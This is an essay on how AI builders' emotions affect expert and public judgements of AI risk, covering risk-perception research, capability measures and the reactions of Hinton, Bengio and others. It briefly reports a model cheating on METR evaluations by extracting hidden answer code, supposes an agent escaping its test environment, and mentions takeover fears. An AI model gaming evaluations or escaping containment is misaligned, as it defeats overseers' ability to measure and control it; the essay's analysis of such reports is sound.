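# How the emotional reactions of AI researchers and engineers shape expert and public judgements of AI risk

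## What counts as an emotional reaction to AI, and which judgements could it shape?

Risk perception is the study of how people judge dangers. It grew out of an argument about nuclear power in the 1960s, when engineers called the reactors safe but much of the public feared them. Researchers set out to learn why the two groups disagreed and found that feeling was part of the reason. The more people dreaded an activity, the riskier they rated it and the more they wanted its risks reduced.

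Many of the loudest warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) come from the people who build it. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) described Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 as the latest in a series of increasingly dire messages from inside the industry. Others who build AI have spoken of excitement, awe or guilt. The weight these statements deserve depends on what the person felt, what the feeling was about and which judgement it could have changed.

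### Affect, emotion and mood

The general term for an emotional reaction is affect, which Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) define in *The Arithmetic of Emotion* as a quality of goodness or badness that a person experiences as a feeling, consciously or not. Affect varies in strength, so it includes both faint unease about a chatbot and terror.

An emotion is a stronger kind of affect and has an object, such as the thing a person is afraid of or guilty about. Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion and Decision Making*, describe it as a coordinated reaction to an event that matters for survival. The reaction includes changes in body and thought, a facial expression, a subjective feeling and an urge to act, such as to approach or withdraw. A mood is milder, lasts longer and need not be about anything. Loose use of these words has caused confusion in psychology. Västfjäll and colleagues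 cite two models of moral judgement that seemed to contradict each other until a reader noticed that "affect" meant mood in one and an immediate moral reaction in the other.

Emotions also differ in their cause. An integral emotion comes from the thing a person is judging, and an incidental emotion comes from something else. Suppose an engineer reads the log of a test in which an AI agent broke out of its closed environment, then estimates the chance that such agents will cause a disaster. If the log frightens her, her fear is integral to that estimate. If she is anxious because a hospital rang about her father an hour earlier, that incidental anxiety is unrelated to AI but may still affect her answer. Lerner and colleagues call integral feelings a defensible input to a decision and incidental ones irrelevant to it.

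An emotion can be a defensible input to a judgement and still mislead. Fear of flying is integral to the choice between a plane and a car, but it leads some people to drive, which carries a much higher risk of death per mile.

Among people who work on AI, the line between integral and incidental emotion is often hard to draw because it depends on the question. A researcher may dread the race between AI companies. That dread is integral when he judges how likely a catastrophe is in the next ten years, since the race is part of what he has to judge, but it is mostly incidental when he judges whether a model already on sale is dangerous. Guilt is even harder to classify because it is about the person's own conduct. It bears directly on whether to stay in the job, but only loosely on what the system will do.

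In practice, emotions are also hard to identify because nearly all the evidence consists of words. A researcher who says "I am scared" may be reporting an emotion, summarising a belief or choosing a phrase that an audience will remember. A second-hand report that a colleague is privately afraid is even weaker evidence.

### Who counts as an expert

An expert is a person who researches or builds AI systems. Studies define the term differently, so a finding about "experts" holds only for the people in that study. At least three groups need to be considered separately, because they see different things, have different interests and came to the field for different reasons.

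Many academic researchers get access to the strongest AI models only when they are released to the public. A survey of people on the author lists of scientific conferences will include many who have never trained a large model.

Company engineers may work with models months before release, and they also have money at stake. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported, citing a former employee, that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their stock vests. It isn't clear whether such a financial interest would lead engineers to understate or overstate risk. They have a reason to play down dangers that might bring regulation, but also a reason to give frightening warnings, which make the product seem powerful.

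Safety researchers are experts whose main work is preventing harm from AI systems. Some took the job because they were already worried, and the job involves looking for failures. High concern in this group may therefore have come before the evidence. The group also overlaps with the other two, since its members work in both universities and companies. Evan Hubinger, for example, leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the effort to make an AI system's aims match those its makers intend).

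Pooling the groups can make expert concern appear to change even when no expert has changed their mind. Suppose, using invented figures, that academics put some risk at 5% on average and safety researchers put it at 30%. A sample in which one person in ten is a safety researcher averages 7.5%. If the next year's sample has four in ten, the average doubles to 15%.

### Three forms of risk judgement

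People express judgements of risk in three main forms, and readers can easily mistake studies that use different forms for studies of the same thing.

A judgement of AI risk can take the form of a probability. Hubinger, as quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His estimate has a stated event and a deadline, which a probability needs to be usable, though "more than 10%" gives only a lower bound. He added that current models are not an extinction threat, so his estimate is about systems that don't exist yet. Nobody could compare it with answers to a survey question that asked about "very bad outcomes" without giving a date.

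A judgement of AI risk can also be a rating of worry, for example on a scale from 1 to 7, or a policy preference, such as support for licensing or a temporary ban on stronger models.

Any of these can change while the others stay the same. A person who watches a film about a runaway AI may go from 3 to 6 on the worry scale and give the same probability as before. Another may hold her probability at 10% for years and begin to favour a pause only once she believes rival countries would keep to one. A third may lower his probability because safety research is going well, yet worry more because the date when he expects the harm is closer. All three people are being consistent, because worry depends on how near a harm is and how easy it is to picture, as well as how likely it is, and a policy preference also depends on costs, trust in government and whether the policy would work.

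Worry ratings are a weak measure of judgement in research on emotion, because worry is itself a feeling. If an experimenter frightens people and they then report more worry, the experimenter has come close to measuring the same thing twice. A change in the probabilities they state, or in the policies they support, would be better evidence that fear had altered their judgement. Tests of the affect heuristic, the habit of judging risks and benefits from one overall feeling, need a measure of judgement that is more than a report of that feeling.

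### Four parts of a judgement about AI risk

Whatever form it takes, a judgement of AI risk combines beliefs about four different matters:

- **Capability:** what AI systems can do, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a bank's software.
- **Tendency:** what they in fact do when they have the chance, including whether they obey a user who asks for something harmful.
- **Containment:** how well the developer's restrictions, monitoring and security hold.
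- **Exposure:** how much damage society would suffer if containment failed, which depends on what people have connected to AI and how well they have defended it.

Evaluators already separate some of these judgements. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed one capability: how much the model might speed up AI research. METR stated that it had not tried to assess the model's alignment properties, which fall under tendency.

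The separation is less clean in practice. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its capability score then depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. The prompts in the test set-up can also affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate does not reflect the model's character alone.

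A rough calculation shows why the four parts matter for emotional reactions. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that AI systems can disable a power grid and, if they can, a 2% chance that one will try. If one tries, she thinks there is a 10% chance that containment fails, and if it fails, a 50% chance that the grid is vulnerable to the attack. Multiplying these gives 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. She then learns that a developer's containment has failed repeatedly, and she raises the 10% to 40%. Her estimate rises fourfold, to 1 in 500, even though her view of AI capability hasn't changed.

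So concern can rise for good reason while capability stays the same, for example after a security failure, after the discovery of a bad tendency in a model that has been on sale for a year, or after hospitals and utilities adopt a system that was harmless in a laboratory. If containment improves faster than capability grows, a calm public may be well informed. A mismatch between trends in public worry and capability is therefore weak evidence of irrationality, unless someone has also checked how the other three parts changed.

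### Two measures of capability

Of the four parts, capability has the longest and most regular series of measurements, and two of them recur in arguments about AI progress.

#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Developers test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A good benchmark wears out quickly, because within months or a few years the best models get nearly everything right and the scores no longer separate them. The research institute Epoch AI deals with this by combining many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

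score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the slope, which sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. With α_b at 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores about 73%, and a model two units above it scores about 88%. Ho and colleagues found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models tested on both.

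Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, scores 130 and GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, scores 150. The units are arbitrary, so only gaps between models and changes in the rate of growth are informative.

The index has several weaknesses, most of which its makers list. The method assumes that one number can capture a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say this is "of course not the case", but they kept the assumption for simplicity. A specialised model can excel in its own field and still get a low score. Developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it to well-known benchmarks. Scores also shift slightly whenever Epoch AI adds data, even for models that nobody has retested. The index's independence is also open to question, because Google DeepMind, whose models it ranks, paid for the methods paper, although Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent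 product.

#### METR's time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures AI capability by task length. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long successful attempts take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

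A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. People often take it to mean that the model can work alone for two hours, but the model usually finishes these tasks much faster than that. The human in the comparison is new to the project, like a freelancer in the first week, so a reader who pictures an experienced employee will overestimate the model.

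Time horizon estimates are imprecise. A main author of the original study, writing for METR (2026) in January, gave the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He also warned that horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. On tasks where a model operates a computer by sight, they were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

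Part of the problem is a shortage of long tasks. In March METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks in its suite, none longer than 30 hours, and it later said that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable. In November METR revised its approach, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the revision added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

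The open-ended tasks respond to an old complaint. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut work that a program can mark right or wrong, and that a horizon measured this way overstates what AI can do in a real job. This objection casts more doubt on the level of capability than on the direction in which it is moving. It also applies to much of what goes into Epoch AI's index, so agreement between the index and the horizon is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent.

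There is also an error in the other direction, because both series consist mainly of models that the public can use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems), Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that companies have stronger models they have not released. If one of those models alarms an engineer, a chart of public models will make it look as if she were reacting to nothing.

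### Three claims to test

A common argument is that everyone should be frightened of AI because the people building it are. This argument conflates three claims that need different evidence.

1. **Feelings move experts' estimates.** If so, an expert's probability of harm should shift with the feeling even when the facts in front of the expert stay the same.
2. **Experts' feelings move the public.** The test is whether an expert's visible fear or excitement adds anything to the effect of the information that comes with it.
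3. **Both follow capability.** A reaction tracks capability if it appears when capability changes, grows with the size of the change and is absent otherwise.

Each claim can be true while the others are false. An engineer's dread might alarm a television audience without changing her own estimate of the risk. She and the audience might also both be responding to a failure of containment that neither capability measure could detect.

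## How can a feeling change an estimate of risk?

Nearly all the evidence that feelings alter judgements of risk comes from students and members of the public, who rated hazards such as nuclear power, cigarettes and terrorism. Most of the experiments asked for a rating of risk from 1 to 7 or 1 to 10, which mixes how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and few asked for a probability. Psychologists have proposed five mechanisms based on this work, some better supported than others.

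### The affect heuristic

The riskier people think a technology is, the less useful they tend to think it is. Yet among technologies still in use, actual risk and benefit should rise together, if they are related at all, because a technology that is both dangerous and useless rarely stays legal for long. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, examined the pattern in people's ratings with two different measures and found it robust. People who liked an activity tended to call it safe and useful, and people who disliked it tended to call it risky and of little use.

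Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argued in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people use their feelings as a mental shortcut when judging risks and benefits. Most people don't know any figures on the harm caused by food preservatives, for example, but they do have a general feeling about them. They use that feeling to judge both how risky and how beneficial preservatives are. A good feeling leads them to judge the risk as low and the benefit as high, and a bad feeling does the reverse.

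The 1994 ratings could also be explained without feelings. A person may judge whether an activity is worthwhile overall and give that judgement whether she is asked about its risk or its benefit. If she thinks a vaccine has a small risk and a huge benefit, she might call it "not at all risky", meaning that the risk is worth taking. Finucane and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and ran two experiments to test their own account.

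In the first experiment, Finucane and colleagues limited the time for thought, on the theory that hurried people rely more on feeling. Fifty-four psychology students in Western Australia rated the risk and benefit of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and surfing. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with a countdown on the screen. For each item, the researchers checked whether students who rated its benefit higher also rated its risk lower. The correlation averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it (0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under pressure and +0.07 without.

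This result is weaker than it looks. When Finucane and colleagues calculated a correlation for each student across the items, the averages were −0.45 for the hurried group and −0.33 for the others, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The experiment also compared quick answers with only slightly slower ones, since the unhurried students took about 5.5 seconds per risk rating, roughly one second more than the hurried group.

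The second experiment is stronger evidence because it tested whether information about a technology's risk changed people's ratings of its benefit, and vice versa. Students at the University of Oregon rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. They then read a paragraph about only the risk or only the benefit of each technology and rated both again. After one group read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the paragraph didn't mention benefits.

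Many individual students didn't react this way. The paragraph shifted the rating it addressed in the intended direction in only half of the 657 trials. In that half, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23% and didn't change in 31%.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with the original paragraphs and 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The table shows the average change in the rating that each paragraph did not cover.

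| Message of the paragraph | Rating it did not cover | Predicted change | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

The prediction failed in the last row. People who read that a technology had little benefit rated it as less beneficial but not as riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that such news may be too dull to make anyone feel worse. Alternatively, people may know that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous, and this knowledge may cancel the effect of the feeling.

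### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An engineer rates an AI system that writes software at 5 out of 10 for benefit and 6 out of 10 for risk. A colleague then tells her only that the system saves its users twice as much time as the company had thought.

| Rating | Before | After, if she relies on the affect heuristic | After, if she relies only on the information |
|---|---|---|---|
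| Benefit | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Risk | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The news makes her like the system more, so the heuristic predicts that she will rate its risk lower. But she has no reason to do so, because she has learned nothing about the system's capability to do harm, its tendencies, its containment or society's exposure to it. She could reasonably become keener to release it, because a policy preference depends on benefits as well as risks, but her estimate of the probability of an accident should not change.

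Some good news should raise her estimate of risk. Suppose the colleague had told her that 200 hospitals now rely on the system. That is a benefit, but it also means that a failure would affect more people. If she followed the heuristic, she would still lower her risk rating when she should raise it.

### Risk as feelings

In the affect heuristic, a feeling is one input to a judgement. In 2001 the economist George Loewenstein, the psychologist Elke Weber and two colleagues proposed the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, which argued that a feeling can also bypass judgement and drive behaviour directly. For example, a man may know that the spider in his bath is harmless and still leave the room, so his estimate of the probability of a bite would not predict his behaviour.

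The hypothesis depends on distinguishing two kinds of emotion. An anticipatory emotion is one a person has now, such as dread at the thought of an accident. An anticipated emotion is one she expects to have later, such as the guilt she would feel if her work contributed to the accident. She can weigh expected guilt like any other consequence of a choice. Dread, however, responds to things that don't affect the odds, such as how easily she can picture the accident and how soon it might come.

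The clearest cases occur as an event draws near. Loewenstein and colleagues described students who agreed to tell a joke in front of their class a week later for a small payment. When the day came, many backed out, though they had learned nothing new about the audience or the joke. However, the 2001 article is a review of other people's experiments, and it covers choices and bodily reactions more than stated probabilities.

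Background mood may also affect how people judge risk, but the findings are mixed. Earlier researchers had put people in a bad mood and found a stronger inverse relation between their judgements of risk and benefit. Efendic and colleagues asked their American participants how pleasant they felt, and found the relation slightly stronger among those who felt better. Few participants felt bad, so the two results may not conflict, but nobody could use them to correct an engineer's risk estimate for her mood that day.

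If the hypothesis is right, a researcher's actions are a poor guide to her estimate of risk. She might resign because the danger feels closer, even though her estimate of its probability has not changed.

### Fear, anger and excitement

Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner, two American psychologists, found in 2000 and 2001 that fear and anger have opposite effects on perceived risk. According to the affect heuristic, both should raise it, because both are bad feelings.

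Lerner and Keltner argue that each emotion comes with a view of the situation, which carries over into other judgements. A frightened person feels uncertain about what will happen and unable to control it. An angry person feels sure about what happened and who is to blame, and believes that people can do something about it. Lerner and Keltner measured how fearful or angry people were by temperament, and in a separate study made people fearful or angry. Fearful people were more pessimistic about their own futures and preferred safe options to gambles, while angry people were more optimistic and more willing to gamble. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

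Lerner and three colleagues then tested the idea on a real danger. About two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, they used news reports and writing tasks to make some of 973 Americans angrier about the attacks and others more afraid. When asked for the probability of various events in the next year, including harm from terrorism, the angry group gave lower estimates than the frightened group. This is the most relevant experiment for judgements of AI risk because participants stated probabilities, the emotion was about the danger they were judging, and the researchers assigned the emotions at random.

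Later work repeats the basic finding. However, in *The Emotional Corona Pandemic*, a student project on fear and anger during the COVID-19 pandemic, Khidri, Lindqvist and colleagues mention a suggestion that mental load weakens the influence of emotion on judgement. This seems to conflict with the assumption behind the time-pressure experiment that people rely more on feeling when they have less capacity to think. Both could be true if quick liking or disliking needs no thought, while fear and anger work partly through the thoughts that come with them, but this is a guess.

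On this account, a researcher who leaves an AI company in anger might give a lower probability of disaster than a colleague who leaves in fear, even if both saw the same test results. Readers who assume that any strong negative emotion inflates an estimate would misjudge the angry researcher's estimate.

The effect of excitement is harder to predict. Lerner and Keltner did not test it, but they found that happy people were optimistic about risk. Excitement is also pleasant, so an excited engineer might underrate danger. A sense of control would strengthen this effect, and someone who builds a system probably feels more control over it than someone who only uses it. However, excitement usually concerns something that has not happened yet, so it may involve more uncertainty than contentment does.

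### Dread and unfamiliarity

Some hazards frighten people far more than their death tolls would suggest. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, contrast two ways of studying this. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, modelled risk in terms of possible outcomes and their probabilities. In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein instead asked people about the qualities of hazards, such as whether exposure was voluntary.

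In one of the large later studies, 175 people rated 90 hazards, from hair dyes and bicycles to nuclear power plants, on 18 characteristics. Ratings on many of the characteristics were correlated, so the researchers reduced them to a few underlying dimensions. Slovic summarised the results in the journal *Science* in 1987 and called the most important dimension dread risk. Hazards score high on it if people see them as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who bears the harm. He called the other main dimension unknown risk, which covers hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood by science or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both.

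Dread risk predicted how risky people rated a hazard, and how strictly they wanted it regulated, better than unfamiliarity did. Unfamiliarity affected how people interpreted accidents. A train crash that kills many passengers may cause little alarm beyond the families involved, because people understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, but the public took it as a sign that the experts did not understand their own reactors. A small failure in a poorly understood AI system could have the same effect, and the inference would not be foolish, because an unexpected failure is evidence about how well people understand the system.

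These studies have two weaknesses as evidence about feeling. The dread dimension includes catastrophic potential and fatal consequences, so a link between dread and perceived risk may only mean that people call a hazard risky when it could kill many of them. To rate dread itself, participants judged whether people in general could think about a hazard calmly or dreaded it at gut level, which they could do correctly without feeling anything themselves.

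### Probability under strong emotion

A feeling can also change how much a probability matters to someone, even when the probability stays the same. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee showed this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid the shock. They asked others the same question about a chance of losing $20. The table gives the median answers.

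| Bad outcome | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The chance of harm was 99 times higher in the right-hand column. People would pay 18 times as much to avoid losing the money but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock, so the odds of a shock made little difference to them.

Rottenstreich and Hsee found a similar effect with a pleasant outcome, but it did not hold up when the experiment was repeated. When they offered people a choice between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star, 70% chose the money. When they offered a 1% chance of one or the other, 65% preferred the chance of the kiss. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the choice with several thousand people and did not find the reversal. It did not repeat the shock experiment, but the payments in that experiment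 were hypothetical, and the case for it would be stronger if the kiss result had replicated.

For AI, the effect would show up mainly in policy preferences. Two people who fear the same catastrophe might both support a ban on stronger models, one because she thinks the chance is 20% and the other because he thinks it is 1% but cannot stop picturing it. Their support for the ban would be very weak evidence of their estimates. Similarly, if a researcher lowered her estimate from 20% to 2%, a frightened audience might react almost as strongly as before.

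### Feelings or reasons?

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg thinks his colleagues have exaggerated the role of emotion. Plans to bury spent nuclear fuel usually meet fierce local opposition, but Sjöberg (2003), in *Risk perception, emotion and policy*, pointed to some then-recent Swedish exceptions. He used them to question the belief that emotion has a very strong effect on attitudes to risk.

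He put the objection more sharply in *Will the Real Meaning of Affect Please Stand Up?* (2006), arguing that perceived risk depends mostly on how severe people think the consequences would be, and that emotion proper has only minor importance. He pointed out that Loewenstein and colleagues had supported their hypothesis with correlations of around 0.3. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other. Here that share is 0.09, so about 90% of the variation in perceived risk remained unexplained. He also wanted researchers to keep the word "affect" for emotion, because if they let it include any opinion that a thing is good or bad, they can count almost every judgement as emotional.

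The complaint about the word is fair, because Finucane and colleagues tested mild liking and disliking of things like natural gas, and their results are little evidence about terror. The statistical point is less decisive, because a correlation of 0.3 describes differences between people and can't show how far fear would move any one person's estimate. Severity is also hard to separate from emotion because, as Sjöberg allows, severe consequences frighten people. The 2001 terrorism experiment avoids this problem, since both groups judged the same events, with the same consequences, and gave different probabilities. So emotion has an effect of its own, though perhaps a small one.

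The other major objection is that risk and benefit may be negatively correlated because people have reasons to rate them that way. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, tested one version of this objection, that people who rate both attributes adjust one answer to fit the other. They had 575 young Swedish adults rate 64 activities. One group rated only risk, another only benefit, and the third both. The correlation was −0.86 between the two single-question groups and −0.85 in the group that rated both, so people do not create the correlation by adjusting their own answers.

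The negative correlation between risk and benefit ratings may simply reflect real differences between the activities. Taking cocaine, smoking and shoplifting were near the top of the risk ratings, and reading, resting and drinking water were at the bottom. Shoplifting really is riskier than reading and does most people less good, so a judge with perfect information and no feelings would also produce a strong negative correlation on that list. The correlation of −0.85 also comes from group averages, which smooth out individual differences. When Skagerlund and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person who rated both risk and benefit, the average was −0.50.

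Skagerlund and colleagues also looked for evidence that feeling was involved by checking which people showed the pattern most strongly. Forty-one university students took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who avoided the intuitive answers showed a weaker inverse relation between risk and benefit. This link was still statistically significant, but only barely, after the researchers controlled for general intelligence (r = 0.32, p = 0.043). With so few students and so many statistical tests, it could easily be chance, and they advise caution. The link also fits both explanations. Careful thinkers may be better at setting a feeling aside, or they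 may just be better at noticing that "Is it risky?" and "Is it worth it?" are different questions.

The one-sided paragraphs are stronger evidence, because the real dangers of nuclear power did not change while people were reading. But even these results might come from reasoning. The paragraph on the benefits of nuclear power mentioned that it already produced a substantial share of American electricity. A reader could infer that something so widely used must be fairly safe, or regulators would have stopped it. Efendic and colleagues accept that neither their replication nor the original study shows that feeling caused the change. *Risk as affect*, a cybersecurity study by Van Schaik, Renaud and colleagues, explains that the question stayed open because the supporting research had not measured affect. Ease of recall is a rival explanation, since Efendic's *How do People Judge Risk?* (2021)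 found that risk judgements responded more to how easily examples came to mind than to feelings about the hazard.

The engineer in the worked example would be wrong to lower her risk rating under either explanation, but the remedy would differ. If liking the system lowered her rating, she might do better to wait until her feelings about the good news had faded, or to ask someone with no attachment to the project. If she had instead answered a question about whether the system was worth having, it would be enough to ask her a more exact question, such as how likely the system is to delete a customer's data in the next year.

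## What have AI researchers and engineers felt about their own work?

Psychologists have rarely studied the emotions of people who build AI. The evidence is mostly interviews, essays, talks and survey answers, often given long after the events they describe. These accounts are most useful when they explain what caused the feeling and which belief changed, because a researcher can be alarmed by a machine, an argument or the way other people behave.

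### Two early alarms

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was alarmed by how people reacted to his own program. In 1966 he published ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by picking keywords out of what a user typed and turning them into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum described his shock at how quickly such a simple program could delude normal people. These reactions made him more worried about users, and so about society's exposure to harm, but didn't raise his opinion of computers.

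I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, changed his mind about machine intelligence, though no particular machine prompted him to. He began a 1965 essay by claiming that human survival depended on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. In autobiographical notes from 1998, he suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". He thought competition between countries would stop anyone from preventing a takeover by machines. James Barrat, who made the notes widely known in *Our Final Invention* (2013), presented them as a warning, but Good wrote little in them about how he felt about his conclusion.

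### Three changes of mind in 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger model GPT-4 in March 2023. Within months, three famous scientists had publicly described their distress.

#### Douglas Hofstadter

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had sharply criticised earlier GPT models. In a podcast interview in June 2023, he said he had once expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years. The computers he grew up with were so rigid that one typing error could ruin a program. Over about two decades, programs for chess, Go and translation weakened that belief, and the new chatbots ended it. Asked how soon machines would eclipse people, he said that part of him thought five years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea. He said that he thought about it every day, that it terrified and depressed him, and that he felt inferior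 to systems that were so much faster and more knowledgeable.

ChatGPT can't be the only cause of Douglas Hofstadter's distress about AI. His former student Melanie Mitchell recounts in a 2019 book that he told a room of Google engineers in 2014 that AI terrified him. He feared then that human creativity would turn out to be easy to mechanise. In 2023, too, much of his distress was about the standing of the human mind, and he called the destruction of humanity only "conceivable". Nobody could work out from his despair how likely he thought extinction was. He hadn't come to trust chatbots either, and The Decoder (2023) quotes him calling it "a deep mistake" to treat such systems as perfectly reliable authorities about the world.

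#### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks, left Google in May 2023. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people, and now thought it was very close. He had once thought AI might take 100 years to reach its 2023 level, according to the journalist Joshua Rothman in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*.

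Hinton's main reason was that thousands of identical copies of a neural network can each study different data, then share what they learn by exchanging adjustments to the strengths of their connections. People can't do this, because no two brains are wired alike. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton also cited GPT-4, which was starting to do commonsense reasoning and knew far more than any person, with far fewer connections than a brain. Engineers had been able to copy networks for decades, but this probably mattered more to him once the networks had useful knowledge to share.

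Geoffrey Hinton's distress seems to have been real. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had been unable to sleep for months. It is less clear whether he felt guilty. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. Rothman, who had interviewed him at length, said Hinton didn't regret it. In CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024), Hinton said he felt no "guilty regret", which he defined as regret for doing something he knew at the time to be wrong. He did wish he had thought about safety earlier.

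A year later, Sun (2025) quoted Hinton as saying that he hadn't been very aware of the risks while he was helping to develop AI. That may be true of the 1980s, but his account leaves out the risk and the motive he described to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a conversation reported in a 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom. Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

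What Hinton worries about has also changed. Fortune (2026) reports that he worried about bad actors and loss of control in 2023, and about mass unemployment in 2025, which he blamed on capitalism rather than AI. He has remained concerned about a machine takeover and has put its chance at 10% to 20%. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he called that figure a "wild guess" and said that comparing AI to a tiger cub was the best way to understand the danger "emotionally".

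#### Yoshua Bengio

The most detailed account comes from Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun. His August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, describes how he encountered the argument for catastrophic risk years before it moved him. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument that a superhuman system might act against human intentions, but he had not "fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

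He also had reasons. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and he expected society to gain a great deal from weaker systems first. He thought it would be hard to design safety measures for machines that nobody yet knew how to build. The systems in his laboratory were also so incompetent that he found it difficult to feel threatened.

When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him more than its mistakes. GPT-4 was then visibly better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing, probably without any fundamental change in design. He had also spent more than two years on his own method that might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. His concern grew over the winter and spring. He signed a public letter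 urging caution about systems stronger than GPT-4, and his reading on safety convinced him that nobody knew how to guarantee control of an AI agent.

In this account, an old argument became frightening because new evidence changed the forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. This resembles the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, in which dread grows as a danger gets closer. But here the danger seemed closer because the forecast had changed, and someone who now expects human-level AI in the next decade rather than the next century has good reason to raise their probability of a disaster by 2040.

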